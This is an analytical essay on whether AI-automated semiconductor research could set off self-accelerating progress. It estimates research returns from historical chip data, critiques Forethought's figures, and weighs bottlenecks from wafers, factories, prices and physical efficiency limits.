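Chip companies don't publish how many people work on making transistors smaller, so in the longer working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues (2017) started with research spending at 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment. They divided that spending by the average income of American men with a university degree to get the number of graduates the money could have paid for. A company that spent $1 billion when graduates earned $100,000 would count as 10,000 researchers, even if half the money went on machines and test wafers.

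They also used patents to estimate how much of a firm's research was about semiconductors. At Intel, the share of patents in that field fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. They estimated that the industry's research effort grew by a factor of 8 to 26 from 1971 to 2014, depending on how much of the research spending they counted. Their main estimate was 18.

Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. That is an increase of 41% a year, which Bloom and colleagues report as a continuous growth rate of 35%. The growth rate stayed the same while effort rose 18-fold, so growth per researcher fell to one-eighteenth, halving about every ten years.

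### The research equation

Economists describe this pattern with the equation

g = θ·S·A^(−β)

where g is the growth rate of chip technology, S is research input, A is the level the technology has reached and θ is a constant. The exponent β sets how quickly research gets harder. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could keep chips improving at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 0.2, each doubling of A cuts the growth per researcher by 13%.

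To keep g constant, S has to grow at β times the growth rate of A. Research input grew by about 7% a year and density by 35%, so β is 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2.

The equation also implies that A^β rises in proportion to all the research done so far. In the long run, A therefore follows cumulative research raised to the power 1/β, much as cost in Wright's law follows cumulative output. This exponent is the returns parameter, r:

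r = 1 ÷ β = 5

Each doubling of cumulative research has produced roughly five doublings of density. A direct count gives nearly the same ratio, since density doubled 21 or 22 times while research effort doubled a little over four times.

| Research that counts | Growth in effort, 1971–2014 | r |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18 times | 5.1 |
| Narrow count of semiconductor research | 8 times | 7.3 |
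| Broad count, with conglomerates and memory makers at half weight | 26 times | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347 times | 2.6 |

The Intel figure is a poor guide to the industry because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of all semiconductor research spending in 1971. But even the Intel figure is well above 1.

The same numbers can look discouraging or encouraging. Bloom and colleagues emphasise that doubling chip density now takes far more researchers than it did in the early 1970s. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early draft, replied that this is hardly surprising, because chips had become about 32 million times as dense as in 1970 and the next doubling would therefore add 32 million times as much density as the first. Bloom and colleagues define a new idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more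 accurate title for their paper.

Semiconductors also had the lowest β of the industries and crops studied, apart from one of two estimates for cotton. For the US economy as a whole, β was 3.4, which makes r about 0.3. For corn yields, β was between 4.5 and 7.2, so r was about 0.2 or less. Research productivity in chips fell fast mainly because the amount of research grew so fast.

### When the researchers run on the chips

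Suppose AI does all the research, and every doubling of A doubles the amount of AI that a fixed budget can run. Then S is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

g = constant × A^(1−β)

If β is below 1 (so r is above 1), growth speeds up as chips improve. If r is below 1, research difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows. The table assumes the first doubling takes two years.

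| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 months | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 24 months | 17 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 24 months | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 | 96 | 192 |

With an r of 5, the equation would imply infinitely many doublings in less than five years. Physical limits make that impossible, so the equation can describe only the early part of such an acceleration.

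How much AI a budget can run depends on computation per dollar, so for this loop A has to measure that rather than density. Epoch AI's two long-run trends for price-performance correspond to continuous growth of 28% and 40% a year. If research effort kept growing at 7% a year, r would be between 4 and 6, so using computation per dollar instead of density makes little difference over the long run.

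### Forethought's estimate

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this reasoning to chips in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The paper describes a "chip technology" loop in which AI does all the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, while people still build and run the factories. It gives this loop about a 65% chance of accelerating by itself if regulation, conflict and other human obstacles don't interfere.

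Forethought starts with an r of 5 for all research inputs together. AI would supply only the cognitive work, which Forethought puts at 60% of those inputs, so r falls to 3. Forethought then doubles r to 6 because better chips would make AI systems more capable as well as more numerous, and lowers it to 4 because returns should decline as chips get closer to physical limits.

Odds of 65% seem low when r is estimated at 4, far above 1. If the only doubt were about the size of r, and it followed a bell curve centred on 4 on a logarithmic scale, a 35% chance that r is below 1 would also imply a one-in-six chance that it is above about 150, which is far outside any historical estimate. Most of the 35% therefore probably reflects doubt about whether the equation would still hold once AI did the research. Forethought calls these numbers "very rough".

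### What AI researchers could do without more wafers

The step from 5 to 3 treats research input as

S = L^0.6 × K^0.4

where L is cognitive work and K is everything else, including machines and test wafers. If L doubles and K stays the same, S rises by 52%, or 0.6 of a doubling. At five doublings of technology for each doubling of research, that gives an r of 3.

With an r of 5 for all inputs, the loop accelerates as long as cognitive work makes up more than 20% of them, so the conclusion would hold even if Forethought's 60% were far too high. The assumption that this share stays fixed matters much more, because it implies that enough cognitive work can always make up for a shortage of wafers.

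An alternative formula makes the two inputs harder to substitute:

S = 1 ÷ (0.6/L + 0.4/K)

| Cognitive work, with other inputs fixed | Research input if the share stays at 60% | Research input if substitution is harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 times | 16 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 times | 63 | 2.5 |

The two formulas give almost the same result for a small increase in cognitive work, but they differ by a factor of 25 for a thousandfold increase. Under the second formula, the loop's rate of improvement would rise to about 1.4 times its starting level by the time cognitive work had grown sixfold, and then fall.

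*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about software research, where the scarce input is computing power for experiments. If computing power and labour are hard to substitute for each other, software alone can cause an intelligence explosion only if research gets easier as technology improves, which the paper describes as implausible. In the chip equation, research getting easier would mean a negative β, but the historical value is 0.2.

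Cognitive work starts with a 60% share in both formulas, so we can't use Forethought's 60% figure to tell which is closer to the truth. A cost share doesn't measure how strong the bottlenecks are, and Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on their strength as well as on the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

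However, K would not stay fixed. If AI made research thinking cheap, companies could spend the savings on machines and wafers. AI could also get more out of each wafer, as in Lam's contest, where combining an engineer with an algorithm roughly halved the cost of developing a recipe. Some of the other inputs are also computing. Better chips make circuit simulations cheaper, but not the etching of test wafers, so chip design fits the first formula better than process development does.

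### Counting smarter AI as well as more AI

When computing gets cheaper, an AI company can run more copies of a model and train a better one. Forethought doubles r on the assumption that these two gains are equal and multiply. Under that assumption, if chips become twice as good, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, each twice as productive, so research labour quadruples.

Running a better model and running more copies compete to some extent, because larger models generally need more computing power. If the better model needs 40% more computing power to produce the same amount of text, doubling the computing power allows only about 1.4 times as many copies.

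In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to multiplying them at all. Many growth models, including the one the AI Futures Project published in 2025, measure research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks instead. "Capability" is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and "efficiency" is how much research AI produces per unit of computing on the tasks it can do.

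If AI can do a share α of the tasks and people have to do the rest, even unlimited computing can raise research output only by a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily work on some tasks can replace work on others. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, AI that can do half the tasks could raise output about sixfold at most. At 90% of tasks, the ceiling is around 370 times.

More computing power brings research closer to the ceiling without raising it, while greater capability raises the ceiling but spreads the same computing power over more tasks. Research therefore needs both, and the weaker of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates. For software research with a fixed stock of chips, Tadepalli's central estimates of these returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations.

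If the same rule applies to chip research, better models can only keep the tasks that AI still can't do from pulling r below 3, not raise r from 3 to 6. The rule may not transfer exactly, because Tadepalli's model covers only the computing that runs AI researchers, while better chips also help train them. But the software estimates give little support for doubling r.

### What else was behind the historical returns

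The starting figure of 5 may be too high, because chipmakers have also drawn on materials science, university physics and ever faster computers. Bloom and colleagues argue that this outside help doesn't undermine their main finding, since it would make chip research look more productive than it is, and they still found a decline. But it could make an estimate of r much too high. If half of the 35% yearly growth came from outside, the industry's own research would account for only 17.5% a year, and r would be 2.5.

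Some of that outside help came from an earlier version of the same loop. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better chips have always powered better chip design tools. The historical r therefore already includes some of the benefit of using computers to design better ones.

Factories also grew and made far more chips over the same period. Production experience and larger orders probably contributed to the gains, especially in price-performance, and adding many AI researchers would not supply either.

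The estimate of r could also be too low. If Bloom and colleagues missed half of the research done in 1971, effort grew only ninefold and r would be nearly 7. To avoid missing early research, they included companies that have since disappeared, such as Fairchild.

Given recent figures, Forethought's allowance for decline looks small for density but not for price-performance. If research effort still grows by 7% a year, TSMC's plan to increase density by a little over 20% in three years implies an r of about 0.9 for density. Price-performance has grown much faster since 2023, and the same growth in research effort would imply an r of nearly 6. But the AI boom has probably made research spending grow faster than before. If effort is now growing by 20% a year, the r for price-performance is only 2.

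The next table adjusts Forethought's calculation for these doubts. The last column assumes that half of past progress came from production experience and from research outside the industry, which is a guess.

| Step | Forethought | No doubling for capability | Also half of past progress from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research inputs | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Cognitive work alone | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
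| Gains in capability | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Decline by one-third | 4 | 2 | 1.0 |

Two substantial changes are needed to bring r down to the threshold, so the argument for acceleration doesn't depend on any one number. But all three columns are based on the assumption that AI labour can keep substituting for machines and wafers. If it can't, r, whatever its initial value, falls as the AI workforce grows.

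### How fast new chips add to AI labour

AI researchers run on all the chips in use, most of which may be older designs. The simple loop leaves this out and assumes that every improvement in chip technology immediately increases AI labour.

Suppose new chips suddenly deliver twice as much computation per dollar. If companies spend the same amount on chips each year and chips last five years, total computing power will be only 20% higher after one year and will take five years to double.

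The delay is much shorter when chip sales are growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, chips sold in the past year provide about 60% of total computing power. Doubling the performance of new chips would make the total 60% higher after one year than it would otherwise have been, and 84% higher after two. But this sales growth depends largely on higher spending, which can't rise this fast indefinitely.

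Companies could also move existing chips from other work to chip research. Raising chip research's share of all AI computing from 1% to 10% would give them ten times as many AI researchers without any new chips, but they could do that only once. After that, growth in the number of AI researchers would depend on new chips again.

The size of the chip stock doesn't change r, so a loop strong enough to accelerate could still do so, but more slowly than in the earlier table. The fourth doubling in that table takes five months, and manufacturers could replace only part of the stock in that time, even if they had the new design ready.

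### A large jump without a lasting acceleration

Automating chip research could bring a burst of progress even if the feedback between better chips and better AI then proved too weak to keep progress accelerating. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) distinguishes this initial speed-up from any later acceleration. It cites a report on chip design whose interviewees guessed that an AI chip designer that thought 100 times as fast as people might raise computation per dollar by 1.5 to 4 times in a year. They thought this would make hardware progress two to four times as fast.

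A 1.5-fold gain, the lower end of that range, would speed up progress only if it came on top of the existing growth in price-performance, which is already about 49% a year.

The interviewees also thought that a "perfect" GPU design might raise computation per dollar by 10 to 100 times or more. That would be an enormous but one-time gain, because GPU design could not be improved further once every chip used the perfect design.

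Under the research equation, even a one-time increase in research would have effects that last for decades. Suppose AI doubled all research inputs once, and they then kept growing by 7% a year. Chip technology would at first improve by 70% a year instead of 35%, continuously compounded. The rate would still be about 47% after ten years and 40% after twenty. Chips would eventually be 32 times as good as they would have been without the doubling, equivalent to a ten-year head start. If AI doubled only the cognitive work, chips would eventually be eight times as good, using Forethought's 60% share for cognitive work.

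These are still level effects, but from the first ten years of chip prices it would be very hard to tell them from a permanent acceleration.

### Models that combine chips and software

Recent models of AI progress concentrate on software, partly because developers can use a better program almost immediately. Chan and colleagues cite historical data on three areas of AI research, which put r for software between 1.2 and 1.9. That is lower than the historical r for chips, so software research seems to get harder faster than chip research. But a software loop doesn't have to wait for factories, and it could be well under way before new chips had any effect.

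In other models, chips and software are separate areas of research that help each other. In 2023 Open Philanthropy published a simulation of software research, hardware research and spending on AI training. It multiplied software by hardware to get "effective compute", so one operation with 2025 software, for example, might be worth ten with 2020 software.

If AI labour depends on chip performance multiplied by software efficiency, the returns from the two add up. Suppose that r is 0.6 for both, so that when the AI workforce doubles, each technology eventually improves by 0.6 of a doubling. Together, these improvements allow 1.2 further doublings of the workforce. This is more than the one doubling that produced them, so progress accelerates, although neither technology's improvement would be enough alone.

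This helps explain why Forethought gives the combination a 75% chance of accelerating, compared with about 50% for software and 65% for chips. If the two loops' chances were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would already be 82.5%. The lower estimate of 75% implies that Forethought thinks the same problem, such as a shortage of experiments, could weaken both.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a network of research fields. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and a richer economy also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't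 prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

Chip research has a supporting role in that simulation, because software is the only field that AI takes over completely. The result suggests that modest automation in other fields could strengthen a software loop, but it doesn't show that chip research could sustain a loop by itself.

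## Physical experiments, factories and physical limits

A better chip takes much longer to put into use than a better program, because people have to process wafers, test whether the chips last, install new machines and sometimes build a new factory. AI can help plan this work, but faster thinking alone doesn't shorten the time it takes to process a wafer or construct a building.

### How long the physical steps take

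A wafer spends roughly 80 to 130 days in the factory on a 7-nanometre process, and newer processes have more steps. AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* put TSMC's 3-nanometre process at well over 1,000 steps. TSMC planned to start mass production on that process in the second half of 2022 but expected no revenue from it until early 2023, because the first wafers would not be finished until then. A team that needs to see a finished wafer before planning the next experiment can run only three or four experiments in a row each year, however fast it analyses the results.

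Chips also have to work for years, and engineers can't wait years to find out whether they do. Instead they run samples hot, which speeds up the slow changes that wear a chip out. A common industry test lasts 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at 125 °C. Engineers estimate how much ageing this represents with the Arrhenius formula:

speed-up = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where E is the energy it takes to set off the wear, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, the test ages a chip 78 times as fast as normal use at 55 °C, so six weeks represent nearly nine years. For a chip that normally runs at 85 °C, they represent only 13 months. A hotter test would be quicker but could cause failures that never happen in normal use. AI might learn to predict failures from early signs of wear, but engineers would have to check those predictions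 against chips that had really aged.

New manufacturing machines take longer still. ASML's High-NA EUV machines can print features as small as 8 nanometres, compared with 13 for its standard EUV machines. *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography* (Middleton, 2024) reports that ASML shipped the first modules to Intel in December 2023, after a decade of research and development. *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* (Tom's Hardware) cites Intel as saying that each production machine arrives in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble.

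Chipmakers then have to show that the machines are reliable enough for production. ASML's chief executive said in early 2025 that this typically takes 12 to 18 months (van Gerven, 2025, *Shipment of ASML’s high-NA tools to start “within a few months”*). In February 2026, van Gerven put high-volume use another two to three years away (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML’s high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase*).

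ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced in July that Intel was already using High NA EUV machines for certain layers of some of its processors. Intel can also print those layers on standard EUV machines, so its production doesn't yet depend on the new ones. TSMC plans to wait until 2030, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call. That is about 17 years after ASML began development. TSMC is waiting partly for commercial reasons, since it expects the machines to be mature and affordable by then.

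Factories also take years to build and bring to full output. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that developing a new process such as A14, building the fab and reaching full output takes five to seven years in total. Wei had reason to stress the difficulty because analysts were asking about new competitors, but outside figures for construction are similar. TrendForce cites a study of 635 fabs by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which found that fabs took an average of 682 days to go from groundbreaking to production between 1990 and 2020.

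### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

The earlier calculation for design schedules also applies to a whole development cycle, which speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

where p is the share of the time that AI affects and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI makes half of the cycle ten times as fast, the result is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8. Even if that half took no time at all, the cycle would run only twice as fast.

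The next table shows what happens if engineers also manage to speed up the physical half.

| Speed of the physical half | Whole cycle, if the other half is 10 times as fast | Whole cycle, if the other half takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times |
| 1.5 times as fast | 2.6 times | 3 times |
| 2 times as fast | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 4 times as fast | 5.7 times | 8 times |

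Once AI does the thinking ten times as fast, speeding it up further shortens the whole cycle only a little. Doubling the speed of the physical steps then shortens the cycle much more than making the thinking instant.

If AI could speed up half of the work on a new process tenfold, a six-year project would take about 3.3 years. But new processes wouldn't necessarily arrive more often. Each TSMC process takes five to seven years to develop, but a new one arrives every three years because TSMC develops several at once. Its 3-nanometre process entered production in 2022 and its 2-nanometre process in 2025, and A14 is due in 2028. As with chip designs, shorter projects would raise the yearly rate of improvement only if TSMC also started new ones more often and each brought as much improvement as before. If both happened, and everything else that improves chips sped up to match, progress would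 be 1.8 times as fast, and a 40% yearly improvement would become 84%.

Long delays also weaken the feedback between better chips and better AI, because the AI systems working on one manufacturing process would run mostly on chips made with earlier processes. Forethought allows only months to bring new technology into existing factories, then many more months to build up a stock of chips. That is reasonable for a new circuit design, but TSMC's five to seven years is a better guide for a new process.

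### Fewer trials and faster factories

AI could shorten some of these durations, none of which is fixed by a law of nature. For example, it could reduce the number of physical experiments needed by simulating some and choosing the rest more carefully.

So far, the evidence that AI can reduce costs is stronger than the evidence that it can save time. In Lam's simulated contest, an engineer working with an algorithm roughly halved the cost, but in the 2025 laser-cutting trial, the automated search was no faster than an engineer. The simulation methods that Lam promoted in October 2026 also reduce the number of test wafers needed, but they don't necessarily save months of work.

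The time experiments take depends on the number of rounds, because engineers can test several recipes in the same round. If each round takes half a day, engineers who test 60 recipes five at a time finish in six days. An algorithm that tests only 30 recipes, one at a time, uses half as many wafers but takes 15 days. To save time, an algorithm has to choose good batches of recipes, or engineers have to trust a simulator enough to skip whole rounds.

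Automated laboratories can also save time by working at night. A laboratory whose staff run experiments for 40 hours a week could do about four times as many if machines ran them around the clock. The automated laboratory that grew gallium oxide films chose 59 recipes in a row without an engineer planning each one. Large chip factories already run day and night, though, so automation would help more in early research than in the final stages of developing a process.

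In the factory itself, wafers spend most of their time in queues, as EmbeddedRelated notes. For a single machine, a standard approximation is

waiting time = V × u ÷ (1 − u) × processing time

where u is the share of the time the machine is busy and V measures how irregular the work is, with a value of 1 for purely random variation. If a machine is busy 90% of the time and V is 1, a wafer waits nine hours for every hour of processing. At 80%, it waits four. A fab could therefore halve its total processing time from ten hours to five by leaving the machine idle more often, but it would make 11% fewer wafers. When customers want every wafer it can produce, that is an expensive choice.

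AI could help by making the work more regular. If it predicted breakdowns and smoothed the flow of wafers well enough to halve V, the total at 90% use would fall from ten hours to 5.5, with no loss of output. The Japanese company Rapidus promises to process urgent 2-nanometre wafers in 15 days, according to Bits&Chips, which suggests how much time there may be to save. But Rapidus doesn't plan mass production until 2027, and a factory can rush some wafers only by making others wait.

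Construction times also vary enough to suggest that better planning would help. In Semiconductor Digest, Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which builds fabs, put the time from permits and design to the first wafers at 38 months in the United States, 34 in Europe, and about 20 for one very large fab in Taiwan. Blaschitz credits Taiwan's experienced builders and suppliers, who need less detailed drawings because they do the same work every day. The gap has widened with time. In the 2010s, fabs took an average of 918 days to build in the United States and 642 in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware.

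As a remedy, Exyte proposes a "digital twin", a detailed computer model that engineers can use to test the factory's systems before anyone builds them. This could help less experienced builders avoid some mistakes. But TSMC builds many of its fabs in Taiwan, where construction is faster and there is less time to save. Bringing American construction up to Taiwanese speed would also be a one-time gain.

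Robots could eventually do some of the building too. A large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of construction work, according to Exyte, and houses about 2,000 processing machines. Forethought argues that very capable AI could shorten the delays in making chips, and it may well be right in the long run. But the robots that learned from pooled experience in 2026 were restocking groceries and packing phones, tasks that took minutes and that they could repeat all day. Assembling a 150-tonne lithography machine takes months, so robots would get far fewer attempts to learn from.

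### More output but higher prices

Demand for AI gives chipmakers more orders and therefore more production experience. TSMC expects its revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026, according to 张, and plans to spend $60–64 billion on new capacity, after spending $101 billion in the previous three years combined. If output grew 44% a year for a long time and each doubling of cumulative output lowered unit cost by 20%, as in the earlier illustration of Wright's law, unit cost would fall by about 11% a year. If output grew 20% a year, unit cost would fall by less than 6% a year.

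During a shortage, sellers can keep the savings from lower production costs instead of cutting prices. TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) reported a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 59.5%. The margin reached 67.7% within three quarters.

| Quarter | TSMC's revenue | Gross margin | Revenue per dollar of production cost |
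|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $33.1 billion | 59.5% | $2.47 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $35.9 billion | 66.2% | $2.96 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $40.2 billion | 67.7% | $3.10 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $46.7 billion | 66.4% | $2.98 |

If TSMC's prices had stayed the same, the increase in its margin to 67.7% would mean that its production costs fell by a fifth. If its costs had stayed the same, it would mean that prices rose by 25%. Either way, the increase could absorb about two years of cost savings at 11% a year. TSMC gives cost savings and fuller factories as the main reasons, along with the exchange rate in one quarter. The margin covers everything TSMC sells, so changes in the mix of products also affect it.

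The small fall in the last row comes more from the time it takes to learn a new process. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes it to growing shipments of 2-nanometre chips, whose production is still new and expensive. The 3-nanometre process entered volume production in late 2022, and in April 2026 TSMC expected its margin to reach the company average only in the second half of 2026. A new process can therefore take nearly four years to become as profitable as older ones.

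The gap between cost and price is much larger for memory. In July 2026, Wei joked about being jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. At that margin, a buyer pays about $7 for every dollar of production cost, compared with $2 at a 50% margin. A manufacturer could make memory more cheaply every year and still charge more for it. In April, Wei had said that rising memory prices were hurting sales of cheaper phones and PCs.

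Higher memory prices can cancel out savings on other parts of an AI chip. A 50% rise would add $1,450 to the cost of making each Nvidia B200, more than the roughly $900 that Nvidia pays TSMC for the chip's logic dies.

Buyers of AI chips have still been getting better value. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance grew 49% a year over a period of very strong demand. Nvidia sells the B200 for roughly five to six times what it costs to make, so it could absorb higher memory prices for a while if competition forced it to, but without that competition it could pass them on to buyers.

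The shortage may last for years because the suppliers of factory equipment also need time to expand. ASML can make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 (ASML, 2026). It plans to add 30% to that capacity for 2027 and is considering another 30% for 2028, which would bring the yearly total to about 110. By October, the company expected demand to exceed even its planned capacity in both years, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

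In an older estimate, SemiAnalysis calculated that ten EUV machines could handle only about 15,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres, because each wafer needs 30 to 35 EUV exposures. At that rate, 65 machines would add capacity for roughly 100,000 wafers a month, though newer machines are faster. Packaging is also a constraint, and Wei said in July that TSMC's capacity for it was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth.

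High prices help pay for research and new factories, so buyers may later recover part of what they lose now through cheaper chips. Prices could also fall quickly when supply catches up. If TSMC's margin fell from 67.7% back to 59.5% with no change in costs, its prices would drop by 20% without advances in technology.

### How much room physics leaves

Even with unlimited money and factories, chips can't become more efficient forever. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least

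k × T × ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. That reduces the disorder in the memory, and under the laws of thermodynamics the surroundings must gain at least as much disorder, in the form of heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Nvidia's H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for each operation on 16-bit numbers, enough to erase roughly 250 million bits at Landauer's limit.

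Practical chips can't get close to that limit with current technology. The most detailed estimate comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the type of circuit in nearly all of today's processors. Ho and colleagues added up the two main uses of energy:

energy per operation = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

The first term is the energy for switching transistors, where Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches. The second is the energy for charging the wires, where C is their capacitance per metre, L is the average length of a wire and V is the voltage. The formula assumes one wire for each transistor that switches.

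A transistor that worked at Landauer's limit would constantly make errors, because heat could flip it at random. Ho and colleagues therefore allowed between 3 × 10^−20 and 10^−18 joules per switch, about 10 to 350 times the limit. They assumed 30 to 3,000 switches for an operation on 4-bit numbers. The low figure covers little more than a bare multiplier, while the high one includes the circuits that control it. For the wires, they considered voltages from 0.1 to 0.6 volts and average lengths from 12.5 to 190 nanometres.

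They then drew values at random from these ranges many times. The central result was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. To compare this with the H100's 16-bit figure, they assumed the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. On that basis, the best possible CMOS processor would be about 207 times as efficient as the H100. The standard deviation was a factor of five, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

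Forethought's newer estimate, from 2025, is similar for the present type of chip, with about a 100-fold improvement remaining, but rises to about a million-fold if technology approaches Landauer's limit. An H100 made a million times as efficient would use only enough energy per 16-bit operation to erase about 250 bits at that limit. By Ho and colleagues' rough figures, a 16-bit multiplier alone switches about 480 transistors, so a million-fold gain would leave almost no energy for reliability, wires or control circuits. Engineers would need a different kind of computer to achieve that gain.

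Reversible computers are one candidate for going beyond Landauer's limit, which applies only to erasing information. They avoid erasure and can in principle recover much of the energy that ordinary circuits turn into heat. Ho and colleagues left them out of the estimate because they would require substantially redesigned circuits.

At Epoch AI's trend of 40% a year, chips will reach the limit of 207 times the H100's efficiency around 2038. If the true limit is five times higher or lower, that date moves about five years later or earlier. If chips have followed the trend since the H100's release in 2022, they have already improved nearly fourfold, which leaves about a 54-fold gain. Doubling the speed of progress from now on would bring chips to the limit in about six years instead of twelve.

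Further improvement may also be much harder than the trend suggests. TSMC says its A14 process will use 25 to 30% less power than its 2-nanometre process at the same speed. The two are three years apart, so efficiency would improve by 10 to 13% a year. Most of a 40% annual gain would have to come from better designs, memory and number formats, and the number formats in AI chips can't reduce precision much further.

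Energy also limits how cheap computing can get. At 2023 prices, an H100 cost $30,000 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If the chip were free, computing on it would be only 11 times cheaper. With the 207-fold gain in energy efficiency as well, it would be about 2,300 times cheaper, assuming electricity prices stayed the same. If price-performance, counting both hardware and electricity, improved by 49% a year, it would reach that limit in a little over 19 years.
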